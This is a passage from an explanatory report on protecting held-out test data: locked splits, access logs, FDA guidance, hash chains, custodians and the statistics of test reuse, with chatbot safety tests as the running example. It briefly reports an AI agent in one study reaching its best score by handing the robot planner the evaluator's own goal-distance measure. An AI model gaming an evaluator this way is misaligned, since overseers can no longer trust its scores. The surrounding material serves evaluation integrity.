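The labels, or answer key, should be stored separately from the inputs, with different access rights. In the held-out studies in *Actions with Receipts*, the researchers froze the model and evaluator settings, ran the system and saved its outputs. They joined the labels to those outputs only after checking the saved records and running the system again. Because the system didn't have the labels while it ran, a bug in it couldn't expose them.

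Hiding the labels is enough only if people can't work them out from the inputs. A software developer might not be able to diagnose a patient from an X-ray, but anyone who reads a request for bomb-making instructions knows that a chatbot should refuse it. A team testing a chatbot therefore has to lock the requests as well as the labels.

### Excluding the split by default

Most accidental openings probably need no bad intent. A developer writes a script that reads every file in the data folder, or an overnight job scores each new version on every available split. Excluding the split by default guards against both. The following is a proposed design, rather than a description of an existing toolkit:

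- The data loader, the function that scripts call to get data, returns only the training and development splits. A request for "all" data doesn't include the locked split. To get it, someone has to name it and supply the hash of a frozen candidate.
- The locked files are outside the project folder, under a separate account. Developers' accounts can't read them. The scoring program's account can.
- An AI agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. The storage that holds the locked split isn't mounted there, which means that it isn't connected to the sandbox at all. The sandbox also contains no password or network route that leads to it.
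- Dashboards, automatic test reports and experiment trackers show development scores only. They don't even show a small arrow for whether the locked score went up.

The loader prevents accidental access, but anyone who can read the files can bypass it, so file permissions are used to block that route. Leaving a folder out of an agent's sandbox protects it much better than telling the agent in its prompt not to open it. In one of Zhou and colleagues' searches, an agent got its best score by giving the robot's planner the evaluator's own measure of distance to the goal. The researchers excluded that design from their claims about usable systems.

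*Auto Research for Materials* (2026) gives a working example of separate permissions. AI agents write code to improve predictions about materials. Their code receives labels for the training data, but only unlabelled inputs for the held-out evaluation data. Only a separate evaluator process can read the held-out labels. After the researchers freeze the agents' code, the evaluator trains and scores each system.

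The scoring program may crash during the final evaluation because nobody has run it on the locked split before. The team can reduce this risk by rehearsing on a dummy split with the same file format.

### Freezing the candidate, scoring it once and publishing

When development ends, the team picks one candidate, freezes the code, model, prompts, thresholds, judge, analysis script and win rule, and records a hash of all the files. If the chatbot runs on another company's servers, the hash can't detect that company's changes to the model. The team should therefore record the exact model version and run the old and new safeguards at the same time, alternating between them, so that any change affects both.

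The scoring program runs both safeguards on the locked requests and saves every answer before it calculates a score. The team should decide beforehand what to do if the run crashes. A sensible rule is that the team may restart the run with the same frozen files if nobody has seen a score, as long as it records the restart. Once someone has seen even a partial score, the split counts as opened. The team records every opening in the access log, including accidental ones.

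The team then publishes the result whether or not the candidate won, because publishing only wins would bring back the selection effect. The team should also label any analysis it thought of after seeing the results, and report which parts of the win rule the candidate failed.

### A full example from surgical video

Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, followed most of these steps in a study of software that monitors gallbladder operations. Before clipping anything closed, a surgeon should establish the "critical view of safety", three visible conditions that help prevent mistaking the bile duct for something else. That mistake can cause lasting injury. The software either confirms the view or prompts the surgeon to keep checking, so its most dangerous error is a false confirmation.

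The researchers used 1,000 videos from a public challenge, which had already assigned 700 to training and 300 to testing. Three experts had rated each video. Standard practice is to set the software's threshold so that it falsely confirms about 10% of inadequate videos on average. The researchers expected these errors to concentrate on "disputed" videos, where one expert had judged the view adequate but the majority had not. They designed a stricter threshold that limits errors on those videos separately.

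They did all their development on the 700 training videos and logged each change to the protocol. They had planned to test a more elaborate model, provided it first met a rule they had written. On the training videos, it improved on the simpler model by only 1 point, with an interval from −3.6 to +5.6. This did not meet the rule, so they made the simpler model their main one before the lock.

They checked that the scoring code exactly reproduced its earlier scores on training videos, then hashed 34 files with SHA-256, including the protocol, the outcomes to be measured, a power calculation, the code, the models and the thresholds. After this lock, they ran the code on the 300 test videos, saved the scores and logged a hash of them. They downloaded the test labels only after logging that hash. They evaluated the test set once and report no deviation from the protocol.

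With the standard threshold, the software falsely confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed videos (21%, p = 0.037). The stricter threshold reduced false confirmations to 2, but it also reduced the share of adequate videos confirmed in time from 35% to 10%.

The main finding passed by a single video. With seven false confirmations instead of eight, the p-value would have been about 0.09. The researchers had calculated 68% power assuming that the test set would contain 58 disputed videos, but it turned out to contain only 39. The result for the stricter threshold is also less certain than "2 of 39" may appear, because the data are compatible with a true error rate of up to 15%, above the 10% limit. The paper describes this as "absence of evidence" of a violation and doesn't claim that the threshold meets the limit.

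It also reports that one test was inconclusive and another succeeded only in part. A comparison between two models met its criterion, but the researchers classed it as exploratory because they realised, after opening the labels, that one model depended indirectly on labels from the development data.

A table in the paper separates the analyses into those fixed before the lock, those run later on development data, and those run later on the test labels. For example, the researchers noticed afterwards that all eight disputed videos lacked one of two conditions, and they marked that observation as post hoc. Another post hoc analysis allowed for similarities between videos from the same country. It put the standard threshold's error rate on disputed videos between 7% and 33%.

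The weak point is proving when the lock was made, because a hash doesn't show when someone calculated it. Xiang and colleagues kept their lock internally, with no outside timestamp, and promised to release the lock file and access log on publication. Until an outsider can confirm the dates, readers have to trust that the lock came before the download. They could have easily avoided this problem by posting the hash in a public, dated place before the download.

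### Stating what would require a new split

Before it opens the locked split, the team should also write down what would make that split unsuitable for further tests. Four events should be on the list:

- The team changes the safeguard because of what it saw in the locked results. Whether some limited reuse is still possible is a separate statistical question.
- Someone finds locked requests, or close copies of them, in the training data, in the development split or on a public website.
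- The team wants to make a broader claim, for example about languages or long conversations that the locked requests don't include.
- The team notices an unexpected pattern in the locked results and wants to confirm it.

Xiang and colleagues did not open the sealed test sets of two other surgical datasets, so those sets may still be useful for checking some of their post hoc findings. A team that collects its own data can prepare for such follow-up checks by locking two or three batches at the start. If the chatbot team's safeguards share as many failures as in the third row of the table, each batch would need about 290 harmful requests, plus enough harmless ones to check for over-refusal.

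## What should an access log record, and who should keep it?

A team that locks its test data still has to show others that nobody opened it early, or more often than the team reports. An access log can provide that evidence if it records every opening, including crashed runs, accidental access and runs whose results the team never publishes.

Some of the most detailed official advice on such logs comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its 2022 guidance, *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data*, is for makers of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, such as possible nodules on a lung scan. Suitable images are hard to obtain, so manufacturers want to test new versions of their software on old cases. But software tested repeatedly on the same cases can become tuned to them, so the FDA discourages reuse and prefers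 newly acquired cases. For manufacturers that still want to reuse test data, it recommends an audit trail and five controls.

The FDA first issued this guidance in July 2012. The current version dates from 28 September 2022, and the FDA's website lists it as final. The 2022 revision made only minor changes to match a new rule on device classification, so the advice on test data is probably more than a decade old. The guidance isn't legally binding, but manufacturers need the FDA's clearance before they can sell these devices, so they have good reason to follow the advice or justify an alternative.

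### Five controls on reused test data

Suppose the chatbot team keeps a pool of 2,000 harmful requests behind the lock and expects to test several safeguards over two years.

The FDA recommends drawing test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time. If each test uses 400 of the 2,000 requests, two tests share 80 requests on average. Suppose the developers fixed every failure from the first test, but the safeguard still fails on 10% of all other requests. It would get a perfect score on the same 400 requests, but it would fail on about 8% of a new random draw, or about 9% if the pool had grown to 4,000. The pool has to grow because each test exposes more of it. After five tests from a fixed pool of 2,000, about two-thirds of the requests would have appeared at least once.

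Manufacturers should also retire data from equipment or imaging protocols that no longer represent current practice. For a chatbot, this could mean retiring attacks that people have stopped using. The team has to decide what to retire without looking at its own scores. The FDA likewise objects to adding cases to the test set because of how the device performs on them.

The FDA wants a small, fixed limit on how many times a manufacturer can use each case, but gives no number. With a limit of two uses per request, the pool of 2,000 requests would allow at most ten tests of 400 requests each. The safe number of uses depends on how much developers learn from each test.

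The manufacturer should also maintain a firewall between the people who assess the device and everyone else, especially its developers. Only the assessment team may see the test data, and it may share only summary results. The FDA compares this with clinical trials, where people who may propose changes to a trial must not know how the treatments compare so far. Detailed scores are particularly useful to developers. If the chatbot developers learned that most failures were requests in Welsh, they could fix Welsh and leave other weaknesses alone. Summary scores reveal less, although developers can still tune to them if they see enough.

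The remaining control is a data access log. Each time anyone accesses the data, the log should record who it was, the test conditions and the summary results.

### Why the log must include unreported results

The FDA gives three purposes for the audit trail:

- to establish that no data leaked between the training and test sets;
- to ensure that the manufacturer fixed the new algorithm before applying it to the test set;
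- to tell the agency how far the manufacturer has already used the same cases to test other software, and with what results, even if it never reported them.

The third purpose is to deal with selection effects. If a company submits a safeguard that beat the baseline at the 5% level, a regulator who knows of only that test would treat the result as fair evidence. If the log shows that the company also tested 19 other candidates on the same requests and never mentioned them, the regulator can correct for those extra tests.

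A manufacturer that reuses cases should also report separate scores for the reused cases and the new ones. A much better score on the reused cases suggests that the developers have tuned the software to them. This check is weak when there are few new cases. Suppose the chatbot team's safeguard fails on 5% of 300 reused requests and 10% of 100 new ones. The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −1 to +11 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The FDA acknowledges that the intervals will be wider for these subsets but still considers the trend helpful.

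### Newer FDA documents

The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which the agency has marked "not for implementation", applies to AI-based devices in general. It explains that FDA reviewers need to know whether the test data are independent of the training data, for example because they come from completely different clinics, and whether the manufacturer has kept the test data away from the developers.

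In *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox*, Lenz and Baumhardt (2025), two consultants at a law firm, read the draft together with a related final guidance document. They conclude that manufacturers should define who has access to each dataset and have a process to prevent unauthorised access to test data. They were struck that the FDA expects such controls even in early research, before a company knows whether it will develop a product. An access log should therefore start on the day the data arrive, because a log that starts with the "official" project leaves out everything people learned from the data before then.

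In August 2026 the FDA also released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and it is open for comment until 19 October 2026. According to a summary by the consulting firm Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper identifies contamination as a problem with public benchmarks and proposes that the experts who grade a device's answers, including any language model used as an expert, should be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the underlying model. The FDA may publish more on the subject, since AI is among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

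### A sample log entry

The following invented entry records the chatbot team's final test. It has more fields than the FDA's minimum because readers also need to know what the team promised before the test and who learned the result.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 3 |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 09:12 to 11:47 UTC |
| Opened by | T. Harwood, evaluation team; approved by M. Silva |
| Purpose | Planned final test of version 14 |
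| Data | Locked batch A: 290 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests; hash of the item file |
| Systems | Version 14 and the old safeguard, with a hash for each; exact chatbot version |
| Win rule | Hash of the rule; outside timestamp of 11 September |
| Earlier access | Entry 2: outside reviewer checked the labels, no scores |
| Run | Completed at the first attempt |
| Harmful answers | Old safeguard 29, version 14 18; fall of 3.8 points (95% interval 1.0 to 6.5) |
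| Harmless requests refused | Old safeguard 31, version 14 36; rise of 0.5 points |
| Who learned what | Whole team: totals. Evaluation team: individual answers |
| Previous entry | Hash of entry 2 |

The scoring program should write the first eight fields before it releases any data. If it wrote the whole entry at the end, someone could watch a partial score come in, stop the run and leave no record. When the program writes those fields first, an abandoned run leaves an entry without a result, which the team then has to explain.

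The log should also record when someone reads the files without scoring anything, which the storage system can do automatically. If a developer accidentally opens a file and reads 12 requests, the entry should list their permanent identifiers so that the team can drop those requests or report results with and without them.

### Data checkout: proving that a plan came first

The FDA's log is mainly for counting uses. *Enabling Confirmatory Secondary Data Analysis by Logging Data Checkout* (Scott and Kline, 2019) proposes a log for establishing the order of events in secondary data analysis, in which researchers use existing data to answer new questions. A researcher can preregister such an analysis, but readers can't tell whether she had found something in the data before she wrote the plan.

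Scott and Kline suggest that data archives keep checkout records, as libraries do. A researcher posts her plan in a public registry, which dates it, and then requests the data. The archive logs who obtained the data and when. If the plan is dated 3 March and she first checked out the data on 10 March, readers can see that she registered the plan before the archive gave her access.

An outside body that collects attacks on chatbots could use the same system. A company would register its frozen safeguard and its rule for what counts as a win before getting access to the attacks. The outside body should log access by team as well as by person. Otherwise, one employee could study the attacks and tell a colleague what to register.

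A checkout record works best for a team's first use of a dataset. The team can keep a copy and remember what was in it, so every later plan it makes comes after access. The archive could avoid this problem by releasing the data in parts, for example one half to explore and the other half only after the team registers a plan.

### An exposure ledger that changed a test's label

A record of past use can also correct researchers' own beliefs about their data. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) had reserved 258 pairs of requests for testing, each with a harmful request and a similar harmless one. They compiled an exposure ledger, which lists the earlier analyses that used each item, and found that 230 of the pairs (89%) had already been used. They then stopped calling the set an untouched test.

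The results on those pairs may still be right, because researchers can use an item in an earlier analysis without letting it influence any later choice. But they can't easily prove that it had no influence, and a reader who sees "untouched" will assume no proof is needed. The 28 unused pairs would have made a very small test. Even if a safeguard had no failures on 28 harmful requests, its true failure rate could be as high as 10%.

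A list of runs might not have revealed the overlap. If a log records only that someone scored "pilot set 2" in March and "test set" in August, readers can't tell that the two sets share items. To find shared items, someone has to compare item identifiers, which requires a record of the items used in each run. The FDA's limit on uses per case requires the same kind of record.

### The ImageNet submissions of 2015

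A log can also reveal rule-breaking. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its organisers ran a yearly contest in image recognition. They kept the test labels private and let teams upload predictions to a server that returned a score. Each team could submit at most twice a week.

In June 2015, the organisers announced that a team from Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. More than 40 of those submissions came within five days in March. The team had reported an error rate of 4.58%, slightly below Google's 4.82%. The organisers asked the team not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months, and the team apologised.

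The rule would have allowed about 47 submissions in that period. But 200 submissions over 30 accounts is about seven each, so checking each account's total would have revealed nothing unusual. The organisers could establish the breach only by linking the accounts to one team. An access log therefore has to record which organisation is behind each opening of the test split, and the custodian has to verify that organisation's identity.

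The submission count also helps readers judge how much the result might be inflated. The test had 100,000 images, so an error rate of 4.6% has a standard error of about 0.07 points. Picking the best of 200 equally good and independent submissions would improve the score by about 0.18 points on average. A team's successive submissions usually make many of the same mistakes, and if their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the gain would be only 0.06 points. Baidu's lead was 0.24 points, so picking the luckiest submission probably doesn't explain all of it. But the team could have gained more by using each score to guide the next version, and we can't work out how much from the number of submissions alone.

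### Hash chains and outside timestamps

The people who keep a log may have reasons to change it later. A hash chain makes such changes harder to hide. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, as in the last row of the sample. If someone changes the result in entry 3, that entry's hash no longer matches the copy in entry 4. They can replace the copy, but that changes entry 4's hash, so they would have to update entry 5 too, and so on to the end of the log.

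Someone who controls the whole log can still rewrite every entry from the third onwards, which takes a computer less than a second. The team can guard against this by regularly sending the newest hash to someone it doesn't control, such as a timestamping service or a public registry. An auditor can then detect a rewritten chain or deleted final entries by comparing the log with the outsider's copy. The surgical-video study's log lacked an outside timestamp. Each entry should also contain a long random string, so that nobody can work out a short result from its hash by trying every possibility.

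A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not that it was the only one. A team could timestamp 20 frozen candidates, test them all and show readers only the timestamp of the best performer. Putting every candidate in one numbered public list prevents this, because readers would see the other 19.

### What no log shows

Even a carefully kept log covers only access through the logging system, and developers can learn about the locked requests in other ways without anyone having bad intent. If a developer downloads the requests once and scores 50 versions on a laptop, the log contains one entry. Someone who helped write the requests may remember them after moving to the development team. An evaluator may mention over lunch that the new safeguard struggles with medical questions.

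People can also enter false information, and a hash chain will preserve it. If two people share a password, the log may attribute one person's access to the other.

An access log gives much stronger evidence against the claim that a test split was untouched than for it. One reliable entry from before the freeze disproves the claim. A log without such an entry supports the claim only as far as readers believe that the log recorded all access. The custodian can strengthen that belief by never handing out copies of the split. Instead, developers send their frozen system to the custodian, who runs it on the test data and returns a score. The team can also record who has moved between evaluation and development, and have both groups sign a statement about what they saw.

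### Who should hold the data and the log?

The cheapest custodian is a separate team within the developer's own company. The FDA recommends this arrangement to manufacturers that reuse test data. The team can test unreleased models without the company sharing them with anyone else. But evaluators and developers usually answer to the same managers, who may want to release the product soon. Outsiders also can't tell whether the two teams stayed separate.

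A benchmark body, an organisation that runs tests for many developers, can give every company the same test and publish all the results. But it may depend on money from the companies it tests, and the ImageNet organisers' experience suggests that it may struggle to find out who is behind an account.

A government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, doesn't sell a competing model and is better suited to holding dangerous test material, such as questions about making biological weapons. However, an institute without legal powers can test only what companies agree to submit, and it may keep results confidential for security or diplomatic reasons. If it publishes only some results, readers face the same selection effect as with a company.

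Different parties can keep the data and the log. In the FDA's scheme, the manufacturer holds the test cases and the regulator gets the audit trail. The chatbot team could likewise keep the requests in-house and send each log entry to an outside auditor as it is recorded. This seems a reasonable minimum for a claim that affects the public, because it takes little effort and prevents the company from quietly dropping failed tests. For claims about severe harms, an outside body should hold the data as well, since an auditor who sees only log entries can't detect copies of the data inside the company.

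### FrontierMath and the funder's access

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows why having an outside custodian isn't enough. The research organisation Epoch AI created it and kept most of the problems private. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved at most 2%. On the same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

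In January 2025, critics objected that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about this. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. He said OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own evaluation. Epoch then set out a plan to keep OpenAI from seeing the solutions to 50 problems.

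The dispute produced no evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but outsiders couldn't rule it out because the safeguard was a verbal promise and nobody published a record of who at OpenAI had opened the files. The held-back problems allow only a rough check like the FDA's comparison of old and new cases. If a model solves about 25% of 250 accessible problems, its score on 50 held-back ones could differ by up to 13 points by chance.

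When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, below the result OpenAI had reported in December. The gap could reflect an inflated claim, but the released model also differed from the December one, OpenAI may have allowed the December model more computing time, and the two evaluations used different sets of problems. Log entries for both tests, with the exact model, settings and list of problems, would have let readers separate these explanations.

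### Does secrecy hide faulty items?

FrontierMath is also the best argument against locking data away. In June 2026, about a year and a half after the benchmark's launch, Epoch published a corrected version. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Thousands of people can try the problems in a public benchmark and report wrong answers, but few people other than the authors and the custodian are in a position to notice them in a private one.

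Faulty items can badly damage a safety claim. Suppose 9 of the chatbot team's 290 "harmful" requests are actually harmless, and the scoring program counts any answer to them as a failure. A perfect safeguard would answer all nine and seem to fail 3% of the time, so nobody could use the test to confirm that its failure rate is below 2%. The opposite error is worse, because if someone has labelled a dangerous request as harmless, the program counts a dangerous answer as a success.

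Custodians can find many of these errors without publishing the data. Before the first test, they can ask independent experts to check a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. If 10% of the items are faulty, an expert who checks 30 of them and recognises every fault has a 96% chance of finding at least one. If the expert finds a fault, the custodian should check the whole set. The experts shouldn't be working on any system that will take the test, and the custodian should record their access in the log.

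Errors in a test sometimes come to light only after it has been run, for example when several strong systems agree on an answer that differs from the official one. Reviewers should then check the disputed items without knowing which system would benefit. The custodian should rescore every system on the corrected set and keep the old scores in the log. Correcting only the items that one company complained about would give that company an advantage.

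Delayed release lets the public check results later. The custodian publishes the hash of the item file at the start, uses the items for a limited time, then replaces them and releases the old ones. Outsiders can use the hash to confirm that the released items are the originals, and can look for mistakes in past results. This fits the FDA's advice to retire old data, but someone has to pay for new items, and some questions about weapons will never be safe to publish.

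Neither reply fully answers the objection. Epoch's correction shows that a custodian can find errors in its own benchmark but may have used the faulty version for a long time first. If a published safety claim depends on a private test, the custodian should report how many items outside experts have checked and how many they found faulty.

### Testing without revealing the model or the questions

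When an outsider tests a private model, one side usually has to reveal a secret. If the custodian sends its questions to the company's servers, the company can store them. If the company gives the custodian a copy of the model, it risks losing its most valuable property. A contract can forbid the company to keep the questions, but the custodian can't easily check that it complies. Mutual privacy means running the test so that neither side learns the other's secret.

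One method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The test has five steps:

1. The company and the custodian inspect the scoring program together and agree on its hash.
2. The chip loads the program and issues a signed certificate containing that hash.
3. Each side checks the certificate and then sends its material in encrypted form, the company its model and the custodian its questions. Only the program inside the enclave can decrypt them.
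4. The program runs the model on the questions and grades the answers.
5. It releases the agreed totals and a signed log entry, then erases everything else.

Having a custodian hold the key to the test questions also solves part of the logging problem. The company needs that key to test its model on them, so it can't run 20 private attempts and report only one. The company and the custodian get the same signed log entry, and neither can later change its copy without the other noticing.

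Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from supposedly secure chips. The agreed program can also reveal something about the questions to the company if it reports which ones the model failed, so it should release only totals. If a judge model grades the answers, it has to run inside the enclave too.

Cryptographers have developed alternatives that don't depend on a trusted chip. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In secure multiparty computation, each side holds a fragment of the data that is meaningless on its own, and the two calculate the result together. Both methods need far more computing than an ordinary test, so they are impractical for the largest language models.

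Mutual privacy makes faulty items harder to find, because the company can't look at a failed question and argue that the answer key is wrong. The custodian therefore has to get the items checked before they go into the enclave. It also needs an agreed procedure for disputes, such as letting an independent expert see the failed questions and the model's answers, and logging each one the expert opens.

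## How often can the same locked split be used?

How often a locked split can be used depends mostly on what the developers learn from each use. If they fix all their candidates beforehand, even a moderately large split can give accurate scores for thousands of them. If each score helps them design the next candidate, a few dozen uses can in theory make the scores badly misleading. Studies of heavily reused benchmarks found much less damage than is theoretically possible, but most of those benchmarks were far larger than a typical safety test.

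### Candidates fixed in advance

Suppose the chatbot team writes k versions of its safeguard before anyone opens the locked split, then scores them all on the same n requests. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any one version's measured failure rate differs from its true rate by more than e is at most 2 × exp(−2e²n).

The union bound extends this to many versions. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that any of the k scores is off by more than e is at most 2k × exp(−2e²n). If the team accepts a probability d of such an error, it needs

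n ≥ ln(2k/d) ÷ (2e²)

The table gives the number of requests for d = 5%.

| Versions scored | All scores within 5 points | All scores within 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 740 | 4,600 |
| 20 | 1,340 | 8,400 |
| 100 | 1,660 | 10,400 |
| 10,000 | 2,580 | 16,100 |

Testing more versions loosens the bound only slowly because k, the number of versions, appears only inside a logarithm. The highest score is still inflated on average, but the bound limits by how much.

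These numbers are conservative because Hoeffding's inequality has to cover a true rate of 50%, where scores are noisiest. For one safeguard that fails about 10% of the time, roughly 140 requests are enough to estimate the failure rate to within 5 percentage points.

### How adaptive reuse can produce a false result

The bound no longer applies if the team uses locked scores to design later versions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how badly the bound can fail. The following version is slightly stronger than theirs.

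A competition has 1,000 hidden labels, each decided by a coin flip, so nobody can predict them with a true accuracy above 50%. A contestant submits random guesses and gets back the accuracy of each submission.

1. A random submission matches 500 labels on average, with a standard deviation of √1,000 ÷ 2, or 15.8. It typically misses 500 by about 0.8 standard deviations, which is 12.6 labels.
2. If a submission scores below 50%, the contestant reverses all its answers. Every submission then matches more than half of the labels, and the average is 512.6, or 51.26%.
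3. For each item, the contestant takes a majority vote of all the submissions.

With 100 submissions, the correct answer to an item leads by about 2.5 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 10. It therefore wins the vote about 60% of the time. With 1,000 submissions, the average lead is 25 votes and the standard deviation is 32, so the correct answer wins about 79% of the time. In general, the apparent accuracy is

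Φ(√(2k ÷ (πn)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. On new labels, the same method is still right only 50% of the time.

Blum and Hardt's contestant discards submissions that score below 50% instead of reversing them, which wastes half of the information. For this contestant, the same calculation gives a score of about 57% after 100 submissions and 71% after 1,000.

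Picking the single best submission does much less harm. The best of 1,000 random submissions would score about 55%. Adaptive reuse is worse because the contestant combines many submissions that each did slightly better than chance by luck. The error from picking among fixed candidates grows roughly with √(ln k ÷ n), while the error from this attack grows with √(k ÷ n). Small test sets are especially vulnerable, since 20 submissions against 200 labels also produce an apparent accuracy of about 60%.

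The union bound fails here because it covers only the 1,000 submissions that the contestant fixed in advance. The final vote was one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible votes, since the contestant could have kept or reversed each submission. Counting every possible vote as a candidate makes the bound valid again, but it then allows an error of 59 points, which is too large to be useful.

Ordinary data analysis by an honest safety team can have the same effect as submitting random guesses. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables unrelated to the labels. The analyst took the seemingly careful step of keeping only variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets of data, then combined the 500 that looked strongest on the training data. The classifier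 scored over 63% on the held-out data, although its true accuracy was 50%.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which sits between the developers and the locked split. The developers can do what they like with their own data, but they can only put questions to the locked split through the algorithm. For each question, such as "How often does this version fail?", it does the following:

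1. It calculates the answer on both the development data and the locked split.
2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, it returns the development answer. It adds random noise to the threshold so that developers can't work out exactly where the cut-off is.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the locked answer with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

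For example, suppose the threshold is about 4 points and a version fails on 6% of development requests. If it fails on 7% of locked requests, the team gets the answer 6%. If it fails on 11%, the team gets an answer such as 10.7% and loses one unit of budget. So the team learns almost nothing about the locked split unless its development score is misleading.

With a large enough split, Thresholdout guarantees that, until the budget runs out, all its answers are close to the true values with high probability. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the split, as long as few of them use up budget. In the simulation with the meaningless variables, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. In a second simulation, where 20 variables carried some information, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

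Suppose the team wants a budget of ten and a 95% chance that all 100 answers are within 5 points. To be large enough under the formula in the paper's main theorem, the locked split would need about 55 million requests. Giving each of the 100 versions its own new split would take only about 166,000 in total. The simulation worked with 10,000 examples because Dwork and colleagues used less noise than the proof requires, and they write that the proof's values aren't meant for direct use. A team that also used less noise might get good protection, but it couldn't cite the theorem as evidence.

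### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a simpler algorithm for competition leaderboards. It keeps the best score so far as the record. If a new submission beats the record by more than a fixed step, the algorithm rounds the new score, publishes it and makes it the new record. Otherwise it repeats the old record.

Suppose the lowest failure rate so far is 8% and the step is 1 point. A version that fails on 7.4% of the locked requests gets the reply "8%", and so does a version that fails on 15%. A version that fails on 6.2% gets the reply "6%".

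The coin-flip attack works poorly against the Ladder because most random guesses don't set a record and so reveal almost nothing. There can also be only about 100 records if each must lower the failure rate by at least 1 percentage point. That greatly reduces the number of different histories that could have led to the current version, so the union bound can cover them all.

The guarantee applies only to the record, which stays close to the true score of the best submission so far. The record's worst-case error grows very slowly with the number of submissions (k), roughly as the cube root of (ln(kn) ÷ n), where n is the number of requests in the split. Under the published formula, keeping the error within 5 points for 100 versions would require about 280,000 requests, more than 100 new splits would need in total. For 1,000 versions, the Ladder needs about 350,000 requests and new splits need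 about 2.1 million.

Blum and Hardt also give a version that doesn't require choosing the step. It updates the record only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They tested it against their attack with 4,000 labels. An ordinary leaderboard's scores soon became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed about as small as you would expect with fixed candidates. They then reran a Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had.

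The Ladder keeps a separate record for each contestant, so a contestant with many accounts gets around it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The organisers would need 30 times as much data against a team with 30 accounts, like the one in the ImageNet case.

### Why evaluators rarely use these algorithms

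Most evaluators return the exact score, a method that *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) calls the "Trivial Mechanism". They probably do this partly because the guarantees require so much data. A safety team with 290 locked requests can't get a useful guarantee from either algorithm.

Both algorithms also withhold information that safety teams want. A team using the Ladder can't tell whether a version that failed to set a record was slightly worse or dangerously worse. Thresholdout adds noise to the answers that matter most, so two teams with identical safeguards could get different published scores. Someone has to run the algorithm on a server that developers can't bypass, and a custodian who already does that can limit the number of tests instead.

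Many developers may also see no need for protection. The Ladder changed little in the real Kaggle competition because there was little overfitting to prevent.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence against worrying about reuse. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same two benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, they selected 2,000 images from the original source. They then tested a wide range of old and new models.

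Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Chance can't explain such large drops, because a score on 10,000 images has a margin of error of about 1 point. The remaining explanations are that the models overfit to the old images or that the new images are harder.

To separate these explanations, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones, whose developers had seen more years of scores on the same images. If reuse had caused the drops, the newer models should have lost the most, but they generally lost less. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% accuracy on ImageNet, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking barely changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

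Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models got almost exactly their original ImageNet scores.

This is strong evidence that the field made real progress despite reusing its tests, but it is less reassuring about the scores themselves. The best CIFAR-10 model had an error rate of 1.6% on the old images and 4.5% on the new ones, nearly three times as high. Harder images can cause that increase without any overfitting, but a safety claim based on the 1.6% would have been wrong either way.

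### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Rebuilding a test always risks making it harder or easier. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* avoids this problem by comparing Kaggle contestants' public scores with their private scores, which they see only at the end. Both scores usually come from random parts of the same test set, so if contestants overfit to the public part, their public scores should be better than their private ones.

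The researchers examined 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Thirty-four of them used accuracy as the score, and in all but one of these, public and private scores rose together almost one for one. The organisers of the exception had not split the data properly at random.

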